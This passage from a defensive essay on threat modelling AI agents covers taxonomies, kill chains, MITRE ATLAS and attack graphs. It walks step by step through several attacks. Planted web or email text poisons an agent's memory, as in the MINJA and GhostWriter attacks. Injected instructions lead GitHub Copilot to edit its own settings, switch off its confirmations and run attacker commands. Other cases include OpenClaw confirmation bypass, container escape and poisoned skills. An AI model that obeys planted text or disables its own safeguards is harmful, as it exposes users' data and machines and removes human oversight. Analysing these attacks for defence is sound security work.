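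The method's more basic weakness is that somebody has to write the rules, and a missing rule hides an attack just as a missing row does. The rules can also make an attack look easier than it is. In Spera's model, an agent never loses a capability it has gained, and a rule applies whenever its conditions hold, even though a model might ignore the planted text or a user might notice the strange address.

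### How often tools depend on each other

The theorem's practical importance depends on how often agents need several things at once. Spera found at least one such joint dependency in 383 of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use, or 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

A run counted if some step needed several capabilities together and none was enough alone. TaskBench comes with human-checked diagrams of which tools depend on which. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies, and two people labelled a tenth of the runs by hand. Their agreement was good, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it doesn't measure how often the program was right. Spera accepts that the program may have counted too many dependencies or too few. The paper lists two more benchmarks for repeating the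 study, with results still "pending".

The dependencies are part of ordinary work. In Spera's invented travel example, an agent needs the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can work out the best price, and nobody is harmed. So the 42.6% is evidence that single arrows misdescribe a large share of real tool use, but it isn't the share of agents with a dangerous combination. The theorem doesn't give that share either. As Wang and colleagues point out, it proves that unsafe combinations can exist but doesn't predict how often they occur.

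### Secure systems that leak when joined

Security researchers met a related problem in the 1980s, while working on computers that held both secret and unclassified information. Goguen and Meseguer had proposed a test called noninterference, which a system passes if removing all its secret inputs does not change the outputs an uncleared user sees. McCullough showed in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) that such guarantees can fail when systems are connected, even if each system meets them alone.

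The original test was for machines whose inputs determine their outputs, and for those machines the guarantee survives. Problems arise with broader versions of the test that also cover machines that can act unpredictably. One version requires that an uncleared user can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US Air Force that McCullough co-wrote, gives an example in which this requirement fails.

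Machine A receives secret signals and also sends some at unpredictable times. It eventually outputs a public "stop", then publicly reports whether the total number of secret signals received and sent so far was odd or even. An uncleared listener learns nothing about the secret inputs from this, because A may have sent an extra secret signal that changed the answer. Machine B does the same, except that it waits for a "stop" from outside.

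Now an engineer connects the two machines so that each one's secret signals go to the other and A's "stop" goes to B. Every signal between them adds one to both totals, so if no other secret signals come in, the machines must give the same answer. A listener who hears "odd" from one and "even" from the other knows that someone outside has sent a secret signal. Each machine's unpredictable signals hid its inputs when it ran alone, but once the machines are connected, comparing their answers cancels those signals out.

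Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* has a shorter example with a single device that combines two secret inputs, *H*₁ and *H*₂, with random bits *R*. Its public output is *L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *H*₂ ⊕ *R*, where ⊕ gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. It also sends *R* out on a secret channel. The public output looks random to anyone without *R*. But if somebody connects the secret channel to the second input, then *H*₂ = *R*, the two copies of *R* cancel, and the device publishes the first secret, because *L* = *H*₁.

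Both examples involve feedback, in which a system's output returns to its input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when systems are combined without feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found much the same for a wider family of guarantees. These guarantees generally still hold when systems run side by side or when one feeds the next in a single direction, but generally don't when there is feedback. An agent can't easily avoid feedback, because its loop returns every tool's result to the model.

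McCullough's remedy was a stricter requirement called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input must not change how a system responds to an ordinary input that immediately follows. Machine B fails this test because one more secret signal just before "stop" changes its answer. Brackin and colleagues prove that systems that pass the test still pass it when connected.

This is a reason to doubt Spera's conclusion that better design of the components can't cure the problem. A strict enough rule for each component can prevent it. In Spera's own example, a company that forbade every agent to send data to strangers would be safe however it combined its agents, though none of them could email a new customer. The theorem rules out relying on the weaker assurance that no agent can do the harm by itself. But it is hard to see how a language model could meet a requirement like restrictiveness, since any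 text it reads may change how it handles the next request.

### What defenders of taxonomies can reply

A taxonomy can undercount risk by leaving out attacks, understating how severe or likely an attack is, or hiding gaps in coverage. People who write taxonomies have good answers to some of these criticisms.

Defenders of a taxonomy can say that it is a vocabulary and was never meant to estimate risk. The names of five abilities are enough to describe all 320 sequences. Chu likewise presents the seven layers as "an analytical framework for locating security controls". This fairly answers the criticism that taxonomies leave out attacks. It also answers the criticisms about severity and likelihood, but only until someone scores the cells, as MAESTRO tells teams to do. It does not answer the criticism that taxonomies hide gaps, because a team can use the grid to put a control in every cell and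 still leave the handoffs between cells unguarded.

Taxonomists can also point out that some entries already name chains. OWASP's top ten includes cascading failures, and Chu describes three chains that cross layers. The first passes from a tool through memory to governance. The second starts with a compromised outside component, which corrupts the model's weights and later its reasoning. In the third, an "infectious jailbreak" (text that makes a model drop its safety rules) spreads between agents. Entries like these let a team record a chain and rate it by the harm at the end, which answers the objection about severity.

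The criticism that taxonomies leave out attacks still holds in a weaker form, because a team can't learn from a general entry for chains which ones its own system allows. For example, the theft of the office assistant's contract goes from a tool to memory and back to tools, and none of Chu's three chains follows that route. The criticisms about gaps and likelihood also still hold, because a team needs to know the individual steps to place a control or estimate the chance of success, and the entry "cascading failures" doesn't list them.

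Finally, a list can count the same attack more than once, as when an assessor enters the supplier's planted sentence in three cells. The 19,656 sequences that 28 cells can form therefore don't prove that 28 cells are too few, although a particular chain may still be missing. Severity can still be underestimated, since three entries rated as minor don't amount to a warning about a stolen contract. Likelihood can be overestimated or underestimated. Treating three entries for one theft as separate threats exaggerates the chance that at least one succeeds. Assessors may also underestimate the chance of that theft if they treat its linked steps as independent.

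The criticism about hidden gaps also holds here, because removing duplicate entries adds no controls. It is the only criticism that none of the three replies weakens.

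## How memory, tools, planning and self-modification pass an attack along

An assessor can look for the gaps between a grid's cells by following data through the agent. For each handoff, the assessor writes down what crosses, how the receiving part treats it, and what a check on either side would look for. Often an attack passes both checks because the sending part has worked correctly and the input to the receiving part looks normal, but the receiving part now trusts the data more than its source justifies. In the office assistant, a stranger's sentence becomes part of a task, then a remembered fact, and finally a reason to change a setting.

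### A tool's result enters the plan

When the office assistant fetches the supplier's page, the page's text becomes part of the model's input. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that the model may then obey planted instructions, and may also lose track of which source a statement came from. Losing track of the source matters even if the planted text contains no instruction. For example, the model may give a planted sentence about the accounts office's new address the same weight as a claim by the user.

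Checking the fetching tool would confirm that it returned the right page unaltered, and checking the user's request would find an ordinary request for a summary. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) imagines a team applying STRIDE to a company's assistant one component at a time, with every component passing. The mailbox passes because access to it requires a login, document search because it filters its inputs, the planner because outsiders can't edit its instructions, and the tools because each is on an approved list. An attack like EchoLeak could still use all four as their designers intended.

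This handoff falls under agent goal hijack in OWASP's top ten. Researchers have studied this part of the agent more than most others. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most attacks target an agent's reasoning or its choice of action.

### A conclusion enters memory

Memory can pass an attack along by storing a conclusion without its source. For example, an assistant might save a note about a supplier without recording the malicious web page it came from. A week later, the model treats the note as background knowledge. A filter on incoming text finds no suspicious phrase, and a person reviewing the memory sees an ordinary note about a supplier. OWASP lists this as memory and context poisoning.

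Dash and colleagues describe four ways for text to get into long-term memory:

1. the agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something;
2. its standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and the model judges that something qualifies;
3. it summarises a long session to free up space, and the summary goes into memory;
4. it turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Only the first requires planted text that looks like a command.

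Researchers built 3,240 test cases from six kinds of planted text and tried them on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. The planted content reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. The researchers then opened a new session and made a related request. When the content had reached memory, it affected the agent's behaviour 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack gives the share of attempts that succeeded at both steps, which averaged about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

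Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to design. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The difference is widest for plausible facts that contain no command, the kind of attack closest to the false note about the supplier. OpenClaw saved these in 8.3% of cases and Hermes in 64.5%. The best of four prompt-injection filters caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs but only 42.5% of those without. However, all the tests used one model, and in the email and web tests the planted text arrived in a block labelled as external data, so the rates in a working system could be quite different.

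*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports the experiment most like the office assistant's case. Its attack, GhostWriter, targets assistants that process each email on arrival and save what they learn. In one version, the attacker sends a message claiming that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the assistant sends the email to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, the planted content was saved to memory about 98% of the time and took effect about 60% of the time. The office assistant's list of approved addresses would be an extra obstacle to this attack until the assistant edited the list.

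### Planting a memory with ordinary questions

Some agents keep one memory for all their users. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can poison a shared memory just by asking questions. The attack, MINJA, works on agents that save each question with the reasoning that answered it and later retrieve similar records as examples to follow.

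Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The agent repeats the remark as the first step of its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks more questions about A, each time with a shorter remark. The agent retrieves the earlier records and follows their example.
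4. Eventually the attacker drops the remark altogether. The memory now contains a normal question about A, with reasoning that leads to B.
5. A doctor asks about A, and the agent retrieves these records and returns B's data.

The doctor's question is legitimate, so a check on it finds nothing wrong. The saved record also looks like the agent's own work because the agent produced it.

Dong and colleagues tried this on a health records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, with nine victim-target pairs in each setting. They mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the redirected reasoning, as did 76.8% of later test questions about the victim. The rate for test questions ranged from 57% for patient records to 98.9% for one version of the shopping agent.

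The attack was hard to detect. A detector that looked specifically for swapped records flagged 131 of 135 attack questions about patients, but none of the 135 in the shopping tests. A more general detector flagged 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patients.

An assessor shouldn't use 76.8% as a forecast, though, because success depends on what the memory already contains. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a health records agent. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on one small model and 53% on another. When the memory held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim, the attack succeeded less than 7% of the time on the first model and never on the second.

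This retest was small, with one pair of patients and two attack questions at a time. The agent also retrieved at most three records, so two good ones could easily crowd out the bad. Dong and colleagues saw a similar decline with patient records, from 69% to 31%, when they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, but in the shopping tests, success stayed above 96%. A full memory therefore offers some protection in some systems. The office assistant might use a genuine note of the supplier's address instead of the false one, but it might still use the false one if that note were worded as an update.

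### A memory changes the choice of tool

A stored entry can also change which tools an agent uses. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 36 tools from each of two popular development kits and made a safe and a risky version of each tool. The agents' instructions favoured the safe version. In one interaction, the researchers had the agent store a standing preference for the risky version. They then erased the conversation, started a new session, gave the agent an ordinary task and recorded which tools it called.

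Agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the risky tool in 97% to 100% of tests when the malicious preference was stored, and never when the stored preference was harmless or there was none. In another experiment, a stored entry changed the order of the steps in 53% to 69% of tests, for example by putting a transfer before the audit that should come first.

When the model uses a preference from memory to make a plan, it treats that preference as the user's wish. Someone checking the memory and the tool call would find only an unremarkable preference and a permitted tool with valid inputs. A list of permitted tools can't show that the agent called them in the wrong order. OWASP classifies this as tool misuse.

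The default set-up favoured the attacker because it told the agent to put stored preferences above its general guidelines. But the attack still succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time without that instruction. Labelling the risky tool as harmful made no difference, and adding 100 harmless records lowered the success rate only to between 92% and 100%. After being corrected in conversation, the agent relapsed every time because the entry was still in memory. A user who notices the office assistant writing to a wrong address should therefore delete the note as well as point out the mistake.

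Summarising each interaction before saving it kept the malicious preference out of memory in more than a third of tests, but every preference that got in took effect. Storing system rules separately from user preferences, and telling the model that the rules take priority, had very different results across models and development kits. The rate of risky choices fell to 3% in the best case and stayed at 100% in the worst.

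Xu and colleagues planted the preference by talking to the agent directly, so their results show what happens once an attack is in memory, but not how often a web page or an email could put it there. The experiments by Dash and colleagues are a better guide to how often that could happen.

### One agent's message becomes another's task

Schneider describes a hypothetical customer service system with four agents. A customer sends a request containing hidden instructions. The first agent sorts requests and passes this one, instructions included, to a second agent that looks up information. The second passes everything to a third, which can change customers' accounts and makes the change the attacker wanted. A supervising agent logs the change as a normal transaction.

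Here a customer's words reach the receiving agent as a task from another agent, and it treats them as already vetted. A check on the first agent shows that it routed a request, and a check on the third shows an instruction from an authorised sender. Verifying the sender's identity wouldn't help, because the second agent did send the message. OWASP lists the message under insecure communication between agents and what follows under cascading failures.

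This handoff has less experimental evidence behind it than the others. Shahriar and colleagues found that benchmarks largely neglect messages between agents, and Baek and colleagues caution that a documented threat may not have been demonstrated on a working agent. The office assistant works alone, so this handoff can happen only if the company connects it to another agent, such as one that pays invoices.

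### How GitHub Copilot could switch off its own approvals

The last handoff is from an agent to its own settings, instructions or skills. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a flaw that allowed this in 2025. Its agent mode in the editor Visual Studio Code asked the user for permission before running commands, but it could create and change files in the current project without asking, and it saved the changes immediately. One of these files contained the project's settings. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security research blog, explains how an attacker could exploit this.

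An experimental option in the project's settings file turned off all of Copilot's confirmations. The researcher planted instructions in a source code file and then used Copilot on it. Copilot followed the instructions and added the option to the settings, which stopped the confirmations immediately. It then ran the attacker's command. In one demonstration the command opened a calculator, and in another it connected the computer to a server that could control it remotely. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, and a web page or a tool's reply could also have carried the instructions.

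The researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. Microsoft confirmed it, later said it had already been tracking it, and released a fix in August. Two other researchers had independently found the same flaw. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10 and reports no known exploitation, and that an attack requires some action from the user.

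The steps fall under three of OWASP's entries. The planted text is agent goal hijack, the change of settings is identity and privilege abuse, and the final command is unexpected code execution. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the public vulnerability record, lists a single category, command injection, which means getting a system to run an attacker's commands. That category fits the result but leaves out that Copilot itself had removed the safeguard.

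Each part had a reasonable design. A coding assistant has to edit project files, and asking before running a command is a sensible control. The edit would pass a check because it was a valid change in a permitted folder, and the command would pass because the settings allowed it.

According to Embrace The Red, threat modelling should easily catch such flaws. It probably would if someone asked which of the files the agent can edit also control it. The office assistant's grid has a row for editing the settings file, but a grid for Copilot might well have had only a row for editing project files.

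The researcher found other files with the same problem. Copilot could edit a file of automatic tasks and add fake tool servers. It could also change other agents' settings if they were stored in the same folder, so an attack on one agent could give another more powers.

### Why self-modification is different

Self-modification can create a new path for an attack or remove a barrier from an old one, whereas the other handoffs use paths that already exist when the assessor examines the agent. Once the attacker's address is in the office assistant's settings, the assistant can write to it in any session, even if the supplier has cleaned up the web page and the user has deleted the false note.

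Some of these changes are easier to anticipate than others. The office assistant can only add addresses to a list, so an analyst can write a rule for that in advance, as in the closure calculation for the contract theft. But Copilot could add a whole tool server, with abilities that nobody had listed. A closure computed from the old list would omit them, which is one reason to redo the estimate after an agent changes itself.

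Agents that write their own skills raise the same problem less obviously. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's private configuration files to a team server. The user also asks the agent to save this as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill, and the new script sends the private files to an outside server. Without the skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

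To measure this, the researchers ran 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. Malicious tasks alternated with harmless ones in groups of three, and each episode ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. They erased everything between tasks except the skill library, so any harm that carried over had to come through the skills. They tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods and recorded separately whether an agent wrote an unsafe skill, retrieved it later and did harm with it. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there.

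Recording the steps separately was useful. One learning method on OpenClaw wrote unsafe skills with very broad instructions, but the agent never retrieved them. A single attack success rate would have been zero, the same as for an agent with no unsafe skills. But a change in how the agent searches its library might lead it to use the unsafe skills.

On average, agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks. The figure was 1.5% when the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, so the malicious tasks caused most of the harm. In two combinations that the team studied more closely, three malicious tasks raised the rate from 16% to 35%, and nine raised it to 41%. But all the agents ran on the same model, and the attacker wrote half of the tasks that they learned from, which is far more influence than one planted web page would have.

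Checking skills both when the agent writes them and when it retrieves them reduced harm on OpenClaw from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed in the new session from 53% to 41%. A gentler version of the check kept that share at 52%, with harm at 5.3%.

The closest OWASP entry for a skill that an agent writes for itself is again memory and context poisoning. The supply chain entry doesn't fit, because these tests involved no outside supplier.

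An agent's memory can make it less safe even without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents behaved less safely as they accumulated experience. In one of the tests, the same models had shown no unsafe behaviour without memory. In a customer service test, the change could be abrupt, and particular experiences could trigger it. A team that looks only for attackers would miss this, though OWASP's entry for rogue agents could cover it.

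### Two aids for tracing handoffs

Schneider's method divides an agent into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and communication between agents. A team using the method lists every point where outside text can enter and writes a concrete story for each. As the story moves from zone to zone, the team asks what could go wrong, which control would stop it, and what would happen if the control failed. The team then turns the worst stories into attack trees, labels each step with an OWASP entry, chooses controls, and looks for ways around them.

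The attack on the office assistant starts with inputs and goes through planning to memory. A week later it returns from memory to planning and ends with the tools. Schneider adds a final check for any session that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, all of which the office assistant has.

Schneider also uses the zones to examine AIUC-1, an externally audited security standard for AI agents. In May 2026, OWASP listed eight gaps in the standard, and he argues that they are at the boundaries between zones. Some clearly are, such as the lack of protection against attackers replaying one agent's messages to another. Others fit less well, such as uncontrolled spending, which he places partly in the agent's loop as a whole.

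He supports the method with his own consulting work and invented examples, so it isn't clear how much more it finds than other methods would. None of the five zones is specifically for the agent's own settings, so a team using the method should probably add one.

The causal threat graph in *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) is a way to draw the same stories. It resembles an attack graph, but a node can also be a stage of the agent's loop. The analyst labels each arrow with the attacker's technique, any necessary condition, and the controls that could block that step. In the office assistant's graph, the arrow from the web page to the false note would be labelled with the technique "planted claim" and the condition "the assistant saves facts from web pages". An arrow with no control on it shows a gap that a full grid can hide.

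Dehghantanha also separates goals that extend an attacker's reach, such as gaining privileges or a lasting foothold, from goals that do the harm, such as stealing data. An assessor can therefore rate the severity of the false note by the outcomes its arrows lead to.

The graph can't contain loops, so an analyst has to draw the planner twice if a memory returns to it in a later session. Self-modification also needs its own node, such as "the attacker's address is on the approved list", with arrows to everything the change makes possible.

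### The office assistant's handoffs

The table traces the contract theft from the supplier's page to the attacker's inbox. Only the fourth handoff creates a new path. The fifth has no OWASP entry because the assistant is doing what the user asked.

| Handoff | What crosses | How the receiving part treats it | Why a check on either side passes | OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page to plan | A claim about a new address | As material for the user's task | The tool fetched the right page, and the user asked for a summary | Agent goal hijack |
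| Plan to memory | A note without its source | As a fact worth keeping | The page had no suspicious phrases, and the note is well formed | Memory and context poisoning |
| Memory to plan, a week later | The false address | As background knowledge | The note looks like any other, and the user's request is genuine | Memory and context poisoning |
| Plan to settings file | The attacker's address | As an approved address | The assistant may edit the file, and the entry is a valid address | Identity and privilege abuse |
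| Local file to plan | The contract | As the document to send | The user asked for this file, and the assistant may read it | None |
| Settings file to email tool | Permission to write to the attacker | As the user's decision | The address is on the list, and the attachment is the right one | Tool misuse |

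## Putting the steps in order with a kill chain

A list of handoffs shows how an attack gets from one part of an agent to the next. A kill chain sorts the same steps into stages. Unlike a matrix, it shows how far an attack has got and what the attacker still has to do.

Lockheed Martin's stages fitted the contract theft poorly, since three of the five steps fell into the last stage. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) propose seven stages designed for language models. "Promptware" is their name for planted text that works like malware, using the permissions and tools of whatever application reads it. They compared the stages with 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, most of them demonstrations by researchers.

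### The seven stages, and how many attacks use each

The last column adds up the entries in their list of incidents.

| Stage | Example | Attacks, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access: planted text reaches the model | A calendar invitation carries instructions to Google Assistant | 36 |
| Privilege escalation: the model acts against its training or instructions | Someone posing as an administrator talks an AI agent out of $47,000 in cryptocurrency | 33 |
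| Reconnaissance: the text gets the model to find out what is within reach | A prompt probes an unfamiliar application for useful data and tools | 1 |
| Persistence: the text survives for later use | An instruction in ChatGPT's memory affects every later chat | 17 |
| Command and control: the attacker can send new orders | ChatGPT repeatedly fetches orders from a page that the attacker updates | 2 |
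| Lateral movement: the attack spreads | An email assistant copies the planted text into its outgoing mail, which other assistants read | 11 |
| Actions on objective: the harm | A Salesforce agent leaks customer records through an approved web domain that had expired, and that an attacker could buy for $5 | 36 |

Reconnaissance comes third because the attacker does it through the planted text, from inside the application, whereas in Lockheed Martin's kill chain the intruder studies the target beforehand. Several stages are optional. An attacker who knows the application can skip reconnaissance, and may not need privilege escalation if the model would carry out the planted request anyway. Command and control, however, requires persistence and an application that fetches text from the internet.

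Lockheed Martin's claim that one control breaks the chain is weaker when attacks can skip stages. A perfect control on persistence would have affected at most 17 of these 36 attacks, and some of those 17 could have done their harm in a single session.

In the paper's table, 22 of the attacks used four or more stages, and none used more than five. The abstract gives the count as "at least twenty-one". The introduction gives it as "at least fifteen", which is the table's count for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

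Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily covered more stages of the kill chain. The average rose from about 2.7 stages in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 after that. Most of this rise depends on the 2023 figure, which comes from three attacks. The researchers also chose prominent incidents, which may not be typical.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a stage. Nine of the 17 attacks with persistence are classified that way because the planted text waits in an email, a document or a similar source until the agent retrieves it. In EchoLeak, one email therefore counts as both initial access and persistence. If this waiting didn't count as persistence, only 17 attacks overall would have four or more stages.

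A longer chain also doesn't mean a worse attack. In two demonstrations, against the coding agent Devin and Anthropic's computer-use agent, planted text got the agent to install ordinary malware, which gave the attacker lasting remote control of the machine. Both attacks score only three stages because the remote control ran outside the model. Ranking attacks by number of stages would put them below EchoLeak.

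Sorting defences by stage is more useful. Brodt and colleagues found that most work addresses initial access and privilege escalation. They list three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. The lack of defences against reconnaissance may matter more than the single recorded case suggests, because Microsoft's red team found that many of its most damaging attack chains began with learning how the system was built.

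### The contract theft in stages

The new stages describe the attack on the office assistant better than the old ones. The supplier's page provides initial access, and the false note provides persistence. Adding the attacker's address to the settings file fits privilege escalation, because Brodt and colleagues use that stage for bypassing an approval. Opening and sending the contract are the actions on objective.

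The stages also show how much time the team has to stop the attack. It has a week to find the false note, but perhaps only seconds between the change of settings and the email. A weekly review of the notes could therefore stop the attack, but one of the settings file would probably come too late.

However, the stages are out of order. The diagram puts privilege escalation second, but here it comes a week after persistence. A team that expected the published order might see the note, find no sign of privilege escalation, and conclude that the attack had failed.

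### ATLAS has columns, but they aren't stages

ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Its matrix has a column for each tactic, with techniques listed underneath. *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025), a Japanese-language introduction by the security company Trend Micro, describes the columns as showing an attack's progress from left to right. The layout suggests a timeline, but a column gives only the purpose of a technique and doesn't specify what has to happen before it.

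The same technique can appear under different tactics. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes two attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, that use the technique of changing an agent's configuration. In one, a script turns off the agent's requests for confirmation, which MITRE records as defence evasion. In the other, a script adds a standing instruction to a file that the agent always loads, which MITRE records as persistence. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows how the attacker gained the ability to change the configuration.

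The July 2026 version of ATLAS has 16 tactics, including command and control, which MITRE added in April 2024, and lateral movement, which it added in October 2025. Claims that ATLAS omits these two are therefore out of date. The lateral movement entry also describes AI agents as attractive targets, because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one phase of a joint project with companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies to ATLAS, and moved it to monthly releases. The case studies are more useful than the extra techniques for tracing a chain, because each one sets out an attack as numbered steps and links each step to the next.

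### Four attacks on OpenClaw

In February 2026, MITRE went further and joined its techniques into a graph. MITRE (2026) investigated four attacks on OpenClaw, all dated within ten days of each other:

- **Exposed control panels, 25 January.** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The configuration files contained passwords and keys for other services. The researcher also used the chat window to get the agent to run commands with full administrator rights inside its container, a closed-off environment on the computer.
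- **A poisoned skill, 26 January.** A researcher put hidden instructions in a skill, published it on a site for sharing skills, and inflated its download count to over 4,000 within an hour. The agent asked the user before running the hidden command, but the command used a web address that looked like the site's own. The demonstration did no harm.
- **A single click, 1 February.** A user clicked a link to a malicious page. Within milliseconds, a script on the page could steal the token that controls OpenClaw, turn off its confirmations, take it out of its container and run commands on the user's computer.
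- **Remote control, 3 February.** Researchers at HiddenLayer, a security company, planted text on a web page that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to separate a user's words from a tool's results. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent ran a script that added instructions to a file it loads in later sessions. After that, a greeting from the user was enough to make the agent fetch and carry out new tasks from the researchers' server.

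The report lists 14 techniques under nine tactics, with the weakness in OpenClaw that each one exploits and any known mitigations. It describes seven of the techniques as new. Mitigations were "still under investigation" for three: malicious links, escape from the container, and changes to the agent's configuration.

MITRE then combined the attack paths from the investigations into one graph and looked for recurring techniques. The common ones were prompt injection, getting the agent to use a tool, and changing its configuration. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls techniques found this way "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on".

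A chokepoint, strictly, is a step that every path has to go through. The steps that MITRE now records for the four attacks don't show one:

| Technique | Control panels | Poisoned skill | Single click | Remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Getting the agent to use a tool | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changing the configuration | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the three techniques appears in all four attacks. The single-click attack worked through the user's browser and OpenClaw's control channel, so a perfect defence against prompt injection wouldn't have stopped it. In the control panel attack, the researcher read the passwords before giving the agent any instructions.

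The three techniques are better described as frequent, though even that description is based on only four cases, all carried out by researchers. MITRE suggests using a technique's maturity, meaning whether anyone has demonstrated it or used it in a real attack, as a rough guide to likelihood. Maturity can help a team decide what to examine first, but it isn't a probability.

In the office assistant, by contrast, editing the settings file is a true chokepoint for theft by email to a new address. It is also the technique for which MITRE had no mitigation.

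### Recording what each step depends on

A link between two steps in an ATLAS case study doesn't always mean that the second depended on the first. In the control panel case, the theft of private conversations comes after the agent runs commands as administrator. But the researcher could have stolen the conversations several steps earlier, using keys from the configuration file. A team that took the links as causes might restrict the agent's commands and wrongly expect the conversations to be safe.

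Attack Flow, a 2022 format from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, can record such dependencies. *Attack Flow v3* (2022) observed that defenders usually track one action at a time, while attackers use several in sequence. A flow has blocks for actions, conditions, and operators such as AND and OR. In the contract theft, an AND operator before the email would join the conditions "the attacker's address is approved" and "the model has the contract".

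*Attack Flow* (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026) describes a fourth version that also accepts ATLAS techniques. Analysts can mark each step as detected, patched or still needing work, so they can see where in the sequence each gap falls. Tan's *Purple Teaming with Attack Flow* recommends concentrating on the start of a flow and its chokepoints instead of defending against every technique.

The new version can use AI to draft a flow from a written report. It can also suggest missing steps, based on which ATT&CK techniques tend to occur together. These suggestions may help with an ordinary network intrusion, but they are probably less useful for a step such as saving a false note, which belongs to ATLAS. Two techniques can often occur together even though neither makes the other possible, so an analyst still has to check each link.

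### Where the stages stop fitting

Brodt and colleagues describe their kill chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". They don't claim that it captures every attack or that the boundaries between stages are always clear. Attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once.

A defence can look deeper than it is when one input carries out several stages of an attack. A single planted paragraph can enter the model's input, get the model to ignore its restrictions and instruct it to carry out the theft. Three filters that all check that paragraph may fail together, even though a diagram would show three separate chances to stop the attack.

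Attacks that branch or loop are also hard to draw as a line of stages. MITRE records OpenClaw's remote control attack as 18 steps, with execution appearing three times and persistence twice. These steps cover only one round of the attack, which could start again at every greeting. The office assistant's false note could likewise misdirect one email after another, each with a different file attached. An attack can also start a second chain, as when planted text gets an agent to install malware that then spreads through the company's network by ordinary means.

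A kill chain also assumes an attacker. Suppose the supplier's page has a typo in its new address. The assistant saves the address, adds it to the approved list a week later, and sends the contract to a stranger. Nobody planted the error, so every stage before the harm is empty, including initial access. A team working only from attackers' stages could easily miss this case. Asking the user to confirm each new address might prevent both the accident and the theft.

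## Building an attack graph of an agent system

An attack graph records what must be true before each step and what becomes true after it, so it can easily include a typo in the supplier's address. A kill chain has no stage for the typo, because no attacker put it there. In the graph, the typo and the sentence an attacker planted are two starting points that can both lead to a stranger receiving the contract.

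To build a graph of an agent, an analyst works through six steps:

1. Choose the outcomes that must not happen, such as a stranger getting the contract.
2. List the starting facts: what the agent can do, what it reads, who can change what it reads, and which controls exist.
3. Write a rule for each step that an attack might include, with the step's conditions and its result.
4. Apply the rules to the facts, as in the closure calculation, until nothing new appears.
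5. Work back from each bad outcome through the rules and facts that led to it. These make up the graph.
6. Check the paths against the real agent, because a mistaken rule produces paths that don't exist.

Software can apply the rules and trace the paths in seconds, but choosing the facts and writing the rules takes judgement, and any errors or gaps in them will carry over into the graph.

### Why graphs of whole states explode

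State graphs such as Phillips and Swiler's have a node for each condition of the whole system, so they grow very quickly. A system with *n* yes-or-no facts has up to 2ⁿ conditions, which is 1,024 for 10 facts and over a million for 20.

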